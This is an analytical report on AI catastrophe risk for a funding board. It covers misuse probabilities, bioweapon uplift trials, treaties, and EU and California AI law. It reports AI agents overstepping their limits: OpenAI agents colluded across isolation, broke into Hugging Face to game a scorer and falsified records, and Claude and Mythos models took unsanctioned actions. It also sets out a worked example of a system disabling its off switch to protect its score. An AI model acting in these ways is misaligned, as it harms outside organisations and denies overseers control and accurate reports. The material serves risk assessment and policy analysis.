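Suppose the world has 200 groups willing to cause a catastrophe, another invented number. The yearly risk is 0.2% if each has the sect's 1 in 100,000 chance, and 18% if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

| Each group's yearly chance | Chance of at least one success in a year | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
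|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 86% |

Most people would call all three chances in the first column "almost impossible", yet a catastrophe within ten years is very unlikely in the top row and very likely in the bottom row. An adviser who gives a legislature only those words leaves out this difference, which is what it most needs to know.

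AI could increase N as well as p by giving some chance of success to groups that previously had none. With 2,000 groups instead of 200, even a 1 in 100,000 chance each produces a yearly risk of 2%.

The formula fails if something affects many groups together. If all 200 need the same material and every supplier refuses to sell it, they all fail. If a company releases an AI model that supplies a skill they all lack, every group's chance of success rises. A board that considers chances of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 per group equally likely should average the two results for the year, which gives a risk of about 9%.

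One applicant to the invented fund proposes to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Suppose the project costs $10 million a year and halves each group's chance of success. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the project cuts the yearly risk from 18.1% to 9.5%. If it is 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk falls from 0.2% to 0.1%. The same money buys about 86 times as much risk reduction in the first case, so evidence about capability could be worth a lot to the board.

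### How much AI helps a novice

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this question. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading language models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

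Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

Because so few people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, and more of them than people without AI completed each of 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

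If the 200 groups each start with a chance of 1 in 100,000, multiplying that chance by 1.4 would raise the yearly risk from 0.2% to about 0.28%, and multiplying it by 2.62 would raise the risk to about 0.52%. Reaching 18% would take a hundredfold increase in each group's chance. The comparison is rough because help with separate tasks might compound over a whole plot, or make no difference if the group is stuck on something else.

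The trial has other limits as a guide to the risk in December 2026. The models it tested are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They studied novices, who often could not tell when a model was wrong, so someone with a biology degree might have gained more. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while real attackers would have to find the equipment and materials themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the trial's design.

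Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more worried in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, another RAND publication. They criticise safety assessments that rely on attackers lacking tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words. They think AI models can describe much of what matters, and conclude from conversations with three 2024 models that these could already guide a motivated user. But they judged only the models' instructions, not whether people could follow them in a laboratory, where most of Hong's participants failed.

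Their argument is stronger on motivation. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. A determined person can study, practise and try again for years, while Hong's participants stopped after eight weeks. Capability therefore depends partly on intent, and an average novice's chance of success may underestimate the chance for the few people who badly want to succeed.

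### What happened when software flaws became easier to find

Attacks on software are common enough to be counted, so they show what can happen when capability grows quickly. Discovering a flaw creates an opportunity for attackers, but it also lets the software's makers fix the flaw. An exploited flaw is one that somebody has used in an attack, which takes both capability and intent.

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). By another count, there were 48,150 in the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws, and says that the share exploited has stayed at about 1.4%.

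The number of attacks can rise even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same, since 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is twice as many as 1.4% of 50,000. The actual increase was smaller because the share had been higher before. It was 2.7% in late 2023, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026). In that period, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% over the previous six months, to 495, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%.

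The 1.4% is also easy to misread as the chance that attackers will use a new flaw. Garrity divides the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in a period, whatever their age, by the number published in the same period. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, deliberately does not report this ratio. More organisations can now register flaws, so the published total grows even when attackers have gained nothing.

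The number of exploited flaws is a better measure for a regulator, and it is rising. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, that Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, more than the 127 they counted in all of 2025. Google's totals are much lower than VulnCheck's, so a regulator should follow one organisation's count over time.

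Garrity's data also show that more opportunities do not automatically produce more attacks. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to the figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. They may lack the time to exploit more, or already have enough for their purposes. But the median time between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited fell from 120 days to 80, and Google's analysts think hackers are getting better at using AI to turn known flaws into attacks. Garrity cautions that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so many attacks on flaws published in 2026 may not have happened yet.

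Many hackers want money or secrets and would gain nothing from a catastrophe, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people who want mass death would act. But for both groups, the number of successful attacks can rise even as the share that succeed falls. A country can tolerate a steady share of successful frauds, but if each successful attack could kill millions, a falling share doesn't make the country safer while the number of successes is rising.

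### Checking for an inflated threat

Analysts can exaggerate both capability and intent. Stigler, who teaches at the US Naval War College, warns that governments work hard to detect threats early but much less hard to notice when they have overstated one. When a government wisely avoids a war, that "quiet success" brings no headlines.

Stigler calls judging whether an adversary will hold back "half the threat equation" and advises against relying on belligerent statements. Leaders often make threats to impress an audience at home. Similarly, an extremist's post boasting of using AI to build a weapon is weak evidence of intent, much weaker than an attempt to buy the equipment.

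Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government suggested that Saddam Hussein might be developing weapons of mass destruction. By the time the invasion began, a majority of Americans believed that Iraq already had them. Stigler thinks repetition alone can have this effect. Similarly, if people keep repeating that AI might one day help a novice make a dangerous virus, listeners could come to believe that it already can.

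Experts can overestimate capability too. Before Hong and colleagues published their results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. Both figures were far too high, and AI produced no measurable gain in completion.

Stigler deliberately leans towards doubt, and sometimes goes too far. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even". Stigler thinks Kennedy exaggerated the threat from the missiles, because the Soviet arsenal later grew more than tenfold and the United States came through safely. But survival is only weak evidence that the danger was small. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 1%, the United States would have had about a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one.

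Stigler also suggests that a country can sometimes wait until a threat becomes concrete, or even until after an attack, but waiting is wise only if the country could absorb the first attack and then respond.

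## Checking for routes to catastrophe that need no malice

The 0.2% yearly risk in the last section came from 200 invented groups that all wanted to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying capability by intent is a sound way to estimate that kind of risk, but it gives the total risk only if every catastrophe requires someone who wants it, as step 2 of the argument assumes.

Criminal law distinguishes a driver who aims a car at someone from one who falls asleep at the wheel, but both can kill. One plausible way for AI to cause a catastrophe without malice would refute the claim that malice is necessary. A funder also needs to know how much evidence supports each route, and whether the route leads to extinction or to a catastrophe people could recover from.

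### Accidents

An accident can begin when people give a machine a powerful ability for a good reason. Somebody then makes a mistake that removes a barrier, the machine operates as if the barrier were still there, and the harm spreads before anyone can stop it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Nobody involved wanted a nuclear war, but an automated system in Petrov's place might have treated the warning as genuine.

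AI developers have made smaller mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests of hacking skill. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the incidents. It had missed a batch of records, and it didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

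Safeguards against misuse can also fail by accident. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. The gap affected the company's assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons. A malicious person would still have had to exploit it.

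None of these errors came close to causing a catastrophe. To cause one, a similar mistake would have to involve a system with access to something that can kill millions, such as nuclear weapons or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. RAND's finding that a nuclear war would leave survivors also applies to a war that starts by mistake. Accidents are therefore a plausible route to catastrophe, but a much less plausible route to extinction.

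### Misaligned goals

The usual argument that a superintelligence could go rogue starts with a badly specified goal. Swoboda and colleagues compare such a goal to the wish of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. A badly specified goal need not be dangerous if people can switch the system off, so the argument also depends on the instrumental convergence thesis, a claim about what a capable system would do to protect its goal.

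A final goal is what a system ultimately aims at, and an instrumental goal is one that helps it get there. Very different final goals can share the same instrumental goals. A system that proves theorems and a system that sells shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. Each also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since the second system would sell fewer shoes if people reprogrammed it to sell hats.

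An invented example shows the reasoning. A system earns one point for each task it completes, and it would complete 100 tasks if nobody interfered. There is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off halfway, after 50 tasks. Its expected score is:

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95

Suppose the system could disable the off switch, but doing so would take the time it needs for two tasks. It would then score 98 for certain. A system that chooses the action with the highest expected score would disable the switch, whatever the tasks are. It does not need to fear death or dislike people to do this.

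The example also shows how the argument can fail. If the designers deduct ten points for disabling the switch, disabling it earns only 88 points, so the system leaves it alone. A system that does not plan ahead has no reason to disable the switch either. But designers who rely on penalties have to cover every kind of interference they would object to, including kinds they have not thought of.

The evidence that AI systems overstep their instructions is much stronger than the evidence that they seek lasting power. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to complete the tasks or appear to do so. However, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

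The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw similar overreach when it tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain these actions.

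People disagree about whether to call such incidents accidents or misalignment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic blamed Claude's break-ins on a configuration error rather than misaligned goals in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. The label affects the remedy, because correct settings would have prevented the four earlier incidents but would not remove a model's tendency to overstep.

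### Competition that rewards cutting corners

Suppose two companies, both run by executives who sincerely care about safety, have each built a new model and want to test it for six months. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors to the other. Both therefore test for two months, although they would prefer that both test for six. If a dangerous fault would have appeared only in the fourth month of testing, both companies release models that contain it.

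Calvin also criticises Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry and has far more influence if it is among the leaders. Even if this is true, any company that believes it will have a strong reason to keep up with less careful rivals.

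Companies can resist this pressure. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a slowdown in August, but only after its agents had attacked another company.

Competition adds to the risk of catastrophe indirectly, by making accidents more likely and giving developers less time to find misaligned goals. A board that has already allowed for competition in its estimates of those two risks should not add a separate figure for it, because that would count the same catastrophes twice.

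### Slow accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe happens suddenly, for example when a superintelligence takes over. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, hacking and weakened institutions, gradually leave society less able to cope. A shock that a healthier society would have survived, such as a war or financial crisis, then causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

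In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could slowly lose influence. Governments need people to work and pay taxes, and companies need employees and customers, which gives ordinary people bargaining power. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could raise its money from a few AI companies and would have less reason to listen to everyone else. Each decision to replace people might look sensible to whoever made it, but together they could leave humanity permanently without control of its future.

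Some critics of the superintelligence scenario find a gradual path to catastrophe more credible. Swoboda and colleagues report the view that a "slow-moving disaster" could develop as existing problems get worse. If so, the choice between present harms and existential risk is partly false, because reducing deepfake fraud or helping people challenge automated decisions might also reduce existential risk.

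This is also the hardest route to test. A forecast of slow decline may have no deadline, and societies often repair damaged institutions. A funder could ask researchers to name measurable signs in advance, such as a falling share of government revenue from taxes on wages.

### The argument from human frailty

Someone who accepts these routes can fall back on a weaker claim, that a catastrophe may not need malice but always needs some human failing. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this view from comments in the popular media and call it the Argument from Human Frailty. They define frailty broadly enough to include ignorance, bias and recklessness, as well as the failings of organisations. In outline, the argument runs:

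1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. Reducing the relevant frailties would therefore reduce the risk.
3. People already have other good reasons to reduce them.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.

This would be convenient for a funder, since careful testing and competent regulators would help with both biased hospital software and dangerous agents. Swoboda and colleagues agree that fixing familiar human limitations could reduce many serious risks, but they object to the conclusion, mostly over what counts as a frailty.

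If frailty means a recognisable failing such as recklessness, step 1 of this argument is probably false in some cases. Research groups that do not know about each other could each publish a result that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with the others. AI systems could also contribute to a dangerous advance, so human failings would not explain every bad decision.

A defender could reply that a lack of coordination and careless delegation to machines are human frailties too. But if every decision that leads to harm counts as a frailty, then every harm from technology is due to frailty, so Step 1 becomes trivially true and no longer helps anyone decide what to fix.

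For the argument to be useful, its defender has to name the frailties that matter, such as deploying an agent without checking whether it obeys a shutdown command. Finding them may require studying the same scenarios that the argument would leave with little funding. This is the more damaging objection because it applies even if step 1 is true.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their frailties well enough. Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, disagree so strongly about the risk that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. If superintelligence is dangerous, humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly.

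The frailty argument does not show that catastrophe requires malice, because human frailty includes mistakes made without any wish to hurt anyone. An engineer might, for example, forget to disconnect a test system from the internet.

### Mueller's defence

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, gives stronger reasons to think that AI is dangerous only in malicious hands. His paper *The Myth of AGI*, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025, identifies three related fallacies behind fears of artificial general intelligence, a term that experts use for anything from human-level ability to superintelligence. A summary from Georgia Tech gives two reasons to doubt that misaligned AI would escape control: people can correct it, and it lacks physical power. If both are true, deliberate misuse makes up a much larger share of the remaining danger.

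Mueller's example of correction is an AI system that learned to circle the course in a boat-racing game because this scored more points than winning. Mueller attributes this to a fault in the reward system, which programmers can fix, and compares it to companies that follow a regulation while still doing bad things.

The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a fault can be corrected only if somebody notices it in time and has the power to stop the system. Anyone watching the boat could see it going in circles, but a fault in a system that hides its behaviour would be much harder to spot. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States for about six years with software that fully controlled emissions only during official tests, until regulators exposed it in 2015.

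The point about physical power is stronger. Like Richards and colleagues, Mueller argues that an AI system would depend on people until it had something like robots, a power source and infrastructure of its own. No AI system today comes close to having these.

But a system might cause a catastrophe with much less, for example by interfering with the computers that run power grids and hospitals. Mueller also argues that physics limits how large a machine can be and how much it can compute. That rules out unlimited intelligence but does not show that the limit is near human ability.

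### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of Mueller's claims. OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model involved was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

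METR examined the reasoning that the agents wrote during their tasks and found that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and tried to get a passing score anyway. Before METR's examination, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions.

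Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was one of the investigators. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that some agents also joined to obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but believed it would help the other agents.

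The incident fits the instrumental convergence thesis quite well, because the ordinary goal of passing a test led agents to seek information and access that belonged to others. It shows that a serious attack can happen without a malicious person, but not that the agents wanted lasting power or would have been willing to kill anyone.

Mueller could fairly reply that people did stop them. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely. (California has since sued the company over the incident.)

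But these corrections came after the attack. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the agents' records it examined. The falsified entries it noticed were small and obvious tests, but anyone who relies on such records to correct a system needs to know that the records are accurate.

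The incident does not undermine Mueller's point about physical power, because the agents operated entirely through computers and nothing they did suggests that they could have kept themselves running without people.

The scale of the attack is well established, but METR's account of the motive is less certain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Readers of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, complained about the narrow scope and about OpenAI's right to redact the report. METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except what the report notes.

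### Why the risk from current models was low

Anthropic's assessment of its own models is another test of Mueller's confidence in correction. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread, undetected misalignment. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm. As ai.rud.is notes, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

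Three METR researchers reviewed this assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

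This supports Mueller's view that today's systems lack the power to cause a catastrophe, but gives little support to the claim that people can reliably correct them. The reassurance could also be temporary. If a model became much better at hacking, planning and persuading people while its goals and safeguards stayed the same, the risk would rise without any increase in human malice.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions during the publication process. They agreed that the risk was low, which is an informed judgement about the models of July 2026 but a poor basis for predicting the risk from later ones.

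### Adding a route without intent

In the invented case, the 200 malicious groups create a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe. Suppose that accidents, misaligned goals and slow accumulation together create another 1% yearly risk of a catastrophe of the same size. This figure is also invented. If the two risks are independent, the total is:

1 − (1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.01198, or about 1.2%

Routes that need no malice account for more than four-fifths of the total risk. Even if all 200 groups gave up, the yearly risk would fall only to 1%. Over ten years, a constant yearly risk of 1.2% adds up to about 11%, while the misuse risk alone adds up to 2%.

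Independence matters much less here than it did for RAND's four conditions, which all have to hold for extinction to happen. Either of these two risks is enough for a catastrophe, so the total risk must lie between 1% and 1.2%, however closely the two are related.

The result depends much more on the invented 1%, as the table shows.

| Yearly risk without malice | Yearly misuse risk | Total | Larger risk |
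|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.21% | Misuse |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | Equal |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | Without malice |
| 1% | 18% | 19% | Misuse |

The last row uses the previous section's higher estimate, which gives each group a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A board member who wants to ignore the routes that need no malice therefore has to argue that their combined probability is small compared with the risk of misuse. Showing that few people want a catastrophe is not enough, because it lowers only the estimated risk of misuse, which makes the other routes a larger share of the total.

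The difference affects what the fund should buy. In the 0.2% case, the $10 million project to screen DNA orders halves the misuse risk and so lowers the total by about 0.1 percentage points. Suppose testing whether AI systems resist being shut down also costs $10 million a year and reduces the 1% risk by a fifth. That would lower the total by about 0.2 percentage points, twice as much for the same money. A board that considered only malicious attackers would give the second project no credit for this reduction.

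## Judging how far laws and treaties deter misuse

Step 3 of the argument is that laws and treaties deter anyone who has the capability and intent to cause a catastrophe. History gives this step some support. Nearly every government has renounced biological and chemical weapons, terrorists have seldom used them, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people once feared. But there has also been a vast secret weapons programme, and a sect that the threat of execution did not deter. Decision-makers need to know whom the law restrains and whether AI changes that.

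### Four ways law can reduce misuse

Laws and treaties can deter misuse by making a penalty likely (deterrence by punishment) or by making the act hard to carry out, for example by controlling the sale of dangerous materials (deterrence by denial). Treaties can also strengthen norms, which are shared beliefs about what is unacceptable. A government that regards germ warfare as disgraceful may never consider it, whatever the penalty. Inspections and reporting requirements help the authorities detect a plot or a weapons programme early enough to stop it.

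A simple model shows why punishment and denial affect different people. Someone who weighs costs against benefits will attempt a crime if:

s × G > c × L

Here s is the chance of success, G is what success is worth to the offender, c is the chance of getting caught and L is what the offender would pay to avoid the punishment. Suppose a fraudster has a 50% chance of gaining $100,000, which is worth $50,000 on average. A 20% chance of a punishment the fraudster would pay $300,000 to avoid costs $60,000 on average, so the fraud isn't worth attempting.

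For someone who expects to die in the attack, L is close to zero, so a harsher sentence makes no difference. Denial can still protect the public because it lowers s, making the attack less likely to succeed even if the attacker isn't deterred.

| Actor | What restrains them | Where this tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Sanctions, retaliation, norms and inspections | Secret programmes, and governments with powerful allies |
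| Companies | Fines, lawsuits and reporting duties | Penalties that cost less than a delay |
| Criminals who want money | Prison, and security that makes crime unprofitable | Countries that do not prosecute them |
| Groups that want mass death | Controls on materials, and early detection | Punishment and norms have little effect |

### The record of the weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors or other system for verifying that members comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

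The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from scientists who defected.

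Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Cheating is hard to detect because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. AI poses the same problem, since a data centre that trains a medical model looks like one that trains a model for hacking.

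The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a stronger case for inspection. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while international inspectors watch. They finished destroying the declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, in July 2023.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American military action, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But inspectors could only remove what they knew about, and investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had continued to use chemical weapons, including in a 2018 attack on Douma that killed 43 people. By then Russia, Syria's ally, had vetoed the renewal of a joint UN investigation. The treaty eliminated most of the weapons but did not reliably punish a government that kept using them.

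Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire any, and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

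Inspectors missed a secret Iraqi nuclear programme in the 1980s because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, governments drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. A regulator that relies on companies to declare their dangerous AI systems could likewise miss the ones they don't declare.

These treaties bind governments, so in 2004 the UN Security Council tried to reach terrorists and smugglers with Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups and to control the materials. The resolution works mostly by keeping weapons and materials out of these groups' reach. A committee collects reports on what countries have done, but there is no automatic penalty for a government that does little, and a smuggler can look for the country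 with the weakest controls.

### A group that punishment did not deter

In March 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Japan had the death penalty for murder and executed 13 of the sect's members in 2018. The sect's leaders had expected a police raid and attacked partly to disrupt the investigation, so the prospect of punishment may have hastened the attack.

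Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, plenty of money and its own buildings, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed, and the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure, which probably saved many lives. Technical difficulty protected the public more than law did. Japan did not specifically ban making sarin until weeks after the attack, and the police had been slow to act against a religious organisation, even though the sect had killed people with sarin in Matsumoto the year before.

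This is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on step 3. If the difficulty of building weapons has prevented much of the misuse that people think law prevented, then an AI system that makes them easier to build would remove a protection that no treaty provides. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that models from mid-2025 made this easier for novices, but that result may not apply to trained chemists like Aum's.

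The Aum case shows that deterrence can fail, but one case cannot show how often it fails or how many others gave up. The police learn about plots that go ahead, but rarely about a chemist who considered one and decided against it.

### Why few attacks do not prove that treaties work

No biological attack is known to have killed thousands of people since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. A supporter could credit the treaty, but a sceptic could reply that biological weapons are hard to make, dangerous to their owners and of little use to most armies, so hardly anyone would have used them anyway.

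Two invented theories show why the number of attacks cannot settle this. In one, the yearly chance of a major attack was always 0.5% and the treaty made no difference. In the other, the chance would have been 5% without the treaty, which cut it by nine-tenths to 0.5%. The chance of 50 years without a major attack is the same in both:

0.995^50 = 0.78, or 78%

The lack of recorded misuse fits both theories equally well. But if the treaty collapsed, the yearly risk would stay the same under the first theory and rise tenfold under the second.

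A better way to judge a treaty is to examine governments' decisions to pursue or give up particular weapons. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan both gave up secret nuclear work under pressure from the United States, which supplied much of their security. This is evidence that outside pressure can change a government's mind, though the alliance deserves as much credit as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles is stronger evidence because inspectors verified it.

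Even a treaty that has worked for fifty years may be less effective against people who use AI. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (April 2026), Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini set out a research agenda based on five expert workshops. They think AI could improve detection and crisis response but could also help both states and private groups develop more sophisticated weapons. They treat the effect on deterrence as a question for research, which is much less confident than step 3.

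### AI law in Europe

Someone who uses AI to plan mass murder already faces punishment under ordinary criminal law. The new AI laws mostly apply to the companies that develop models. These laws can make misuse more difficult or help detect it, but they add little to the punishment an attacker expects.

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document the models, summarise the training data for the public and adopt a copyright policy. If training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". The supplier must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

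The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a supplier up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, which is large enough to affect safety decisions.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. They cover violations of rights and large-scale manipulation as well as weapons and loss of control, so one law can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. But the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, and CSIS notes that it does not require outside evaluations.

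### California's law and the incident it missed

In August 2024, eight members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom of California about SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". The bill would have required the leading AI companies to undergo annual outside audits and maintain a way to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned a year later with a weaker bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

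The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. It has to summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of risks from models it uses internally. The law also bans misleading statements about these risks and protects employees who report serious dangers. The Soviet case suggests that the protection for employees could matter a great deal, because insiders may be the only people who know about a violation.

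California's law defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than the invented fund does. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control, so the law covers some catastrophes that could happen without malice.

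Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the incidents that count involve physical injury or a catastrophic risk that has already caused harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce such deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

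OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after the law took effect. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A lawyer could dispute this, because METR later found that some of the agents had falsified their records, and the test they were taking was of hacking rather than deception. But a law meant to give early warning is badly designed if officials can read it as excluding such a clear warning.

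Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is harder to check, since nobody applied the bill, and audits might have missed the same faults that OpenAI missed. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047. After the attack, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and a far smaller share for the largest. If a three-month delay would cost a company $50 million in sales, a single penalty gives it little financial reason to wait, though bad publicity or penalties for repeated violations might persuade it to.

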